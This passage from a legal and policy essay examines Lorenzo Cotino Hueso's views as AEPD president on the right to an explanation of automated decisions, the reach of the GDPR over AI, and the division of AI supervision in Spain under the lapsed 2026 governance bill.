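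Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it therefore mostly covers decisions that a person really makes. Unlike Article 86, the GDPR covers simple formulas that are not AI and systems that are not high-risk.

Article 86 partly corrects the imbalance Cotino described in the draft Act, which offered the people affected very little. The final Act also says "deployer" instead of "user", which removes the misunderstanding he complained about. Internal transparency, in his sense, still matters because a bank that has bought its software can explain the system's role only if the supplier has told it enough.

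It is not entirely clear when Article 86 will start to apply. The Act set 2 August 2026 for it and for most of the high-risk duties, but Parliament and the Council have since agreed to postpone those duties. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is not necessarily postponed too. But a bank could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until the rules classifying its software as high-risk take effect, and those rules are in the postponed chapter. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

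### What if the explanation is wrong, or no use?

Even a legally correct explanation may not help. In *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), Edwards and Veale doubted that a right to explanation was the remedy people needed and looked to other parts of the GDPR, such as impact assessments and certification. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they accepted that meaningful information was more feasible than many people thought, but warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people have the illusion of a remedy but get little real help. Individual rights leave each person to ask, understand the answer and then challenge it.

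If the bank explains its neural network with a simpler model that imitates it, the simpler model may also be wrong about the case it is supposed to explain. Cotino Hueso reported a related warning from NIST, the US standards institute, that explanations can be inconsistent and that people can draw the wrong conclusions from them. He also noted, citing the Dutch guidelines, that putting a result into plain language does not test it.

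The Court's suggestion about different data avoids part of this problem. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had already developed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, as a way around the legal and technical barriers to explaining how a complex model works. The bank can test its explanation about the €3,000 by changing the debt figure and running the software again. If the result is still a refusal, the explanation is false.

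But several changes might have reversed the refusal, and the bank chooses which one to mention. It could tell the applicant to reduce her debts without mentioning that a different postcode would also have been enough. The debt looks like a reasonable ground for refusal, but the postcode might point to discrimination. To check for that, she would need the auditor, with access to the software and to other people's results.

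The bank could also avoid much of the difficulty by choosing a model that its staff can follow. Under the Dutch guidelines, authorities should use simple methods where possible and justify using AI, for example by showing that it gives much better results. Selbst and Powles went further and accepted that nobody may lawfully use a technology that cannot provide what the law requires. That seems right for loans and jobs, where it is reasonable to accept a slightly less accurate score so that people can challenge it. It is harder to accept for a medical system that detects more tumours than any model a doctor could follow.

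Cotino's approach can accommodate most of these objections because he has always called for records and audits as well as an individual explanation. Records and audits can show whether the explanation is true. CK's case shows why they matter. The information she received contradicted the assessment that had kept her from getting the contract, and more than five years after she won in court, judges were still working out what the company had to tell her.

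## How far does data protection law reach over AI, and who should enforce it in Spain?

Data protection law applies to every AI system that processes information about identifiable people, and as president of the AEPD, Cotino claims authority over all of those systems for his agency. Before he took the job, he argued that the law was too narrow to deal with AI. The Spanish government wanted AESIA to do most of the supervision under the AI Act, but its bill lapsed in October 2026, when the prime minister called an early election.

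### A law that can stretch no further

Cotino Hueso (2022) wrote *Ni los desarrolladores de inteligencia artificial, ni los sistemas autónomos son ángeles* in June 2022 as the introduction to Palma Ortigosa's book on automated decisions. He was glad that lawyers had begun to apply data protection law to AI. But legislators had not written the GDPR with AI in mind, and he thought the law "no da más de sí" (roughly, "can stretch no further").

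Consent was part of the problem. Cotino said in 2017 that it no longer protected people, and by 2022 he thought it left them worse off than if the platform had never asked, in which case they could at least complain. People click "accept" automatically, and the platform can then do almost anything with their data and cite their consent.

The law also depends on individuals noticing a harm and claiming their rights. Cotino compared this model to a sticking plaster because it helps only after the injury. AI often affects a whole group without any member noticing. The law is also difficult to apply when AI sorts people into groups without using personal data, which Cotino considered common.

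Suppose a council wants to cut some bus routes, so it buys anonymous statistics on how mobile phones move around the city and analyses them with software. In one district, many older residents have no smartphone or leave it at home, so the software finds few passengers there and proposes cutting the route. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, and these residents do not appear in the data. They have no file to request and no individual decision to contest.

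The argument is weaker when an organisation applies the group profile to a particular person. An insurer might learn from anonymous statistics that one postcode produces expensive claims, and then raise the premium of a customer who lives there. To do that it has to use her address, which is personal data, so the GDPR applies from that point. This still leaves a large gap for decisions about places, services and whole populations, but a smaller one than Cotino's phrase suggests.

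### What he wanted to add

Cotino's main proposal was to apply the basic principles of data protection to non-personal data. The principles he listed included accuracy, security and minimisation (a controller should use no more data than it needs). He thought safeguards for the people behind the data mattered more than whether the data counted as personal.

The accuracy principle would help in the bus case, because the council would have to check whether its statistics represent older residents. The minimisation principle would not, since it exists to limit intrusion into people's lives and the council has too little information about the people who are about to lose their bus.

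Cotino also wanted to broaden the impact assessments that the GDPR already requires controllers to carry out for risky processing. He credited the legal scholar Mantelero with a wider approach, and proposed "multi-risk" assessments that would cover discrimination, other fundamental rights, the environment and social interests as well as privacy. The council would then have to consider who could no longer reach the hospital. He noted that the AEPD and the British ICO had already begun to move in this direction in their guidance.

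Finally, Cotino wanted civil society to take part, because individuals often cannot see the harm. A pensioners' association might spot the missing passengers before the council cut the route. He also mentioned collective legal action to protect interests that don't belong to any one person.

The AI Act has since adopted some of this. It sets quality standards for the data behind high-risk systems, whether or not the data are personal, and it requires some organisations to assess the impact on fundamental rights. But software that plans bus routes is probably not high-risk, so neither requirement would apply to our council. In his November 2025 talk, Cotino Hueso described the impact assessment as an extension of the one in the GDPR. He also asked whether data that are not personal at first should still meet quality standards, given the effects they may have later. This is a cautious version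 of his 2022 proposal.

### Does the president contradict the professor?

At the hearing before his appointment in February 2025, Cotino told the deputies that the AEPD already had competence over all data processing with AI (Congreso de los Diputados, 2025). Nine months later, as president, he said that this would remain true whatever Spain's future AI law provided. He added that data protection had become a way to protect other fundamental rights in the digital world.

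This does not legally conflict with what he wrote in 2022, because the AEPD can be competent wherever the law applies even if the law does not reach everything it should. He also repeated his criticism at the hearing, saying that new technologies often have no perceptible effect on an individual but do affect society, for example through their impact on democracy, and that the law should start to provide collective protection. In 2022 he had criticized the law's scope, but he already regarded the GDPR's method of assessing risks in advance as the best model for regulating AI.

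However, Cotino's claims about how often AI uses personal data conflict. In 2022 he thought AI commonly built group profiles without personal data, but in 2025 he said it was very difficult to find digital processing that did not involve personal data. The second claim suits his position as head of a data protection agency. In the same speech he also made the more modest claim that the most sensitive AI systems usually process personal data. That is easier to defend, since recruitment, credit and policing all concern identifiable people, and it is enough to give the agency a large role.

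The AEPD's competence is also limited to what an AI system does with personal data. The agency can order a company to stop using people's photographs, but the GDPR does not let it demand the technical documentation that the AI Act requires from suppliers. An authority can demand that documentation only if Spain gives it powers under the AI Act.

### Who would supervise facial recognition?

The government presented a first draft of its AI governance bill in March 2025. The digital transformation minister, Óscar López, argued that the same technology could help to research cancer or to spread lies and attack democracy, so it needed to be used and governed well (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2025). The cabinet sent the finished bill to Congress on 26 May 2026. In its announcement that day, the ministry also promised an inventory of the AI systems that central government uses in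 administrative procedures (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026).

Suppose the police want to connect the cameras in a city square to software that compares every passing face with a list of wanted people. Under the AI Act and the explanatory memorandum of the bill, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), this would happen:

1. The police would need a national law. The AI Act bans live facial recognition by police in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack. A country can use these exceptions only if its own law sets detailed rules for authorising them.
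2. If the software needed an outside assessment before the police could use it, the AEPD would carry it out. The AI Act gives this task to the supervisor when the user is a police force.
3. The AEPD would then check that the supplier and the police complied with the AI Act, because the bill put it in charge of biometric identification.
4. The AEPD would also supervise the use of the faces as personal data, under a 2021 law on police data instead of the GDPR. The judiciary and the public prosecutor have their own supervisors for data that serve judicial purposes.
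5. A passer-by could complain through a single contact point at AESIA. The complaint alone would not make her a party to any penalty proceedings.
6. The AEPD could fine the supplier. A public body such as the police would receive a reprimand and an order to put things right.

The AEPD does most of the work in this example, but the bill gave it few other areas.

| Where the AI is used | Supervisor under the June 2026 bill |
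|---|---|
| Biometric identification and categorisation | AEPD |
| Border control | AEPD |
| Courts | General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ) |
| Products with their own safety rules, such as toys and medical devices | The existing regulator |
| Elections | AESIA |
| Other cases | AESIA |

The government said it had divided the work because AI systems vary so much and each supervisor needs expertise in its own field. It chose the AEPD for borders because the AI Act requires a particularly independent supervisor there, and for biometrics because of the agency's specialist knowledge. The single contact point was meant to make it easier to file complaints.

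These are sensible reasons, but the bill did not apply the one about independence consistently. The AI Act requires the same independence for supervising systems used in policing and elections, yet the memorandum expressly assigns election systems to AESIA, which answers to a ministry. "Other cases" also seems to include police software that does not use biometrics, such as a program that estimates whether a suspect will reoffend. The bill would have turned AESIA into another kind of public body within six months, but the memorandum does not specify which kind or how independent it would be. At his hearing, Cotino had suggested a law to guarantee AESIA's independence because it would deal with fundamental rights. He otherwise supported the new agency and thought Spain was right to move early.

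The other difficulty is that the two laws overlap. In 2022 Cotino wrote that the GDPR and the future AI Act seemed disconnected from each other, whereas the government's memorandum describes them as fully and coherently coordinated. The example of the bank's loan software supports his view. AESIA, or a financial supervisor, might be satisfied with the staff's oversight of the system, while the AEPD might find that nobody takes part in the individual refusals, so that Article 22 applies. Both could be right, but the bank would have to satisfy both. The bill had rules on concurrent penalties, which would help with a double fine but not with contradictory advice.

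At the hearing Cotino was more worried about the opposite problem, that no authority would be responsible for some matters. He called this the greatest danger and warned that the division of powers would not be entirely clear.

### What the AEPD objected to

The agency's legal service reviewed an earlier draft of the bill, which had 37 articles instead of the final 41. The AEPD (2026) objected above all to provisions that would have made it dependent on AESIA. If an authority lacked resources, AESIA could have handled its cases and even exercised its public powers. Authorities would have had to report to AESIA every year on their staff and money, although under the AI Act, member states report on this only every two years, and to the Commission. Anonymous tips would have gone to AESIA first. The AEPD wanted independent authorities to be exempt from all these provisions.

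The final bill met some of this. According to its memorandum, AESIA's help required an agreement and could never compromise another authority's independence.

The government expected the law to cost nothing, because other authorities could get technical help from AESIA. The AEPD also objected to this, saying that the AI Act obliges the state to give each authority adequate resources, and that technical help does not cover work such as handling complaints or withdrawing products from the market. It had asked for €3 million for a new AI department with 31 posts and 7 support posts, and now wanted another €450,000 for 7 more posts.

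Cotino's figures at the hearing make this request easier to understand. The agency had about 250 employees and received 24,000 complaints a year, up from 2,000 in 2008, when it had the same number of staff. Complaints per employee therefore rose from 8 to 96, though the workload has not grown quite so fast because, as Cotino said in November 2025, the agency rejects more than 90% of complaints as insufficiently founded. He told the deputies that he wanted to try reorganising the agency before asking for more support, but that cooperating with AESIA would need resources.

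The AEPD objected that the draft punished the police for using live facial recognition without authorisation but contained no rules on how to obtain that authorisation. According to esmartcity.es (2025), the first draft included an annex of cases in which the use of AI systems could be authorised. The AEPD noted that the government had since removed the authorisation rules, so the offence referred to rules that no longer existed. It recommended either restoring the rules or dropping the offence. The memorandum of the June bill does not mention such rules either.

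The agency also asked the government to reconsider whether the agency should supervise certain crime-fighting systems, including live facial recognition by police. It thought the bodies that supervise judicial data were better placed to do so. This is surprising, because Cotino had told Congress that the agency would almost inevitably have to act on facial recognition and police use.

In June 2026 Cotino was worried that the bill did not involve the AEPD enough, according to ElHuffPost's *Lorenzo Cotino (AEPD): 'No llegamos tan lejos como China o EEUU'* (2026). He expected facial recognition to come to public places in Spain and said it needed safeguards. Four days later, the headline of ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) quoted his warning that society should be vigilant.

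His concern is fair, but the AEPD's own advice weakens it. The agency had asked to give up supervising police systems, so it has little reason to object to losing that role. It has a stronger objection to the choice of replacement, since it had proposed supervisors with guaranteed independence and the bill apparently left some of these systems to AESIA.

### After the election was called

None of this became law. Pedro Sánchez announced on 5 October 2026 that Spain would vote on 29 November, and the bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved (González Senosiain, 2026, *La IA ya no está en el horizonte*). Caballero (2026), in *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario*, also listed the regulation of AI among the laws that parliament would not pass. More than 300 measures lapsed with the bill. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) explains that parliament can debate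 them again only if someone reintroduces them and the procedure starts from the beginning.

This leaves AESIA's power to fine uncertain. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reported that AESIA had been able to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. But in its memorandum, the government gave as one reason for proposing the bill that only a statute can define offences and give an authority the power to punish them. A company that AESIA fined now would probably quote that passage in court.

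The AI Act itself still applies directly, including its ban on live facial recognition by police. The police cannot use the exceptions to the ban without national rules, so for now cameras in Spain must stay disconnected from facial recognition software. De la Serna (2026) reported in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* that new transparency duties took effect in August 2026, but that the EU had postponed the protections against AI tools in employment and migration.

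The delay strengthens Cotino's case for using data protection law, which needs no new bill. The AEPD relied on that law in September when it warned about CV screening. In October it advised people using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, to set clear limits, avoid giving the agents permanent authorisation, and review their memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). This is only advice, but it shows that the AEPD does not intend to wait for powers under the AI Act.

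### Training data and the meaning of "personal data"

Developers train AI systems on large amounts of data, often including personal data. In November 2025, Cotino Hueso gave the example of a company that filters CVs under contract for a public body and also uses them to train its model. He considered this unacceptable without a proper legal basis, because the applicants supplied their data for a different purpose. He therefore advised public bodies to follow the data through the whole chain of suppliers and to write specific limits on how it can be used into contracts, because a general promise to obey the law was not enough.

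He was just as strict about public bodies that want to train AI on their own data, and said they generally struggle to do so lawfully without a law that expressly allows it. But he said it was up to legislators, if they want innovation, to pass clear rules that permit such training with safeguards. In May 2026 the agency again asked for "clear" rules on the use of personal data, according to ECIJA.

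This position is reasonable for a regulator, who has to apply the law as it stands. But it means a hospital with useful records may have to wait years for permission, while a less careful company trains its model first and argues about the legal basis later.

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would treat information as non-personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it, even if another organisation can. If a hospital replaced patients' names with codes and sent the records to an AI developer, the data might remain personal for the hospital, which has the key, but not for the developer.

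Shortly before the proposal came out, Cotino said in his talk that narrowing the definition would have a considerable impact, because data protection law would no longer apply to whatever the new definition excluded. He also thought the reform might bring legal certainty, but he neither supported nor opposed it.

He had good reason to be more critical. The AEPD can claim authority over AI only where personal data is involved, so a narrower definition of personal data would reduce the agency's reach even if its formal powers stayed the same. It would also widen the gap he had described in 2022. The developer might build profiles of patient groups from the coded records, and no one could use data protection law to make it check whether the profiles were accurate.
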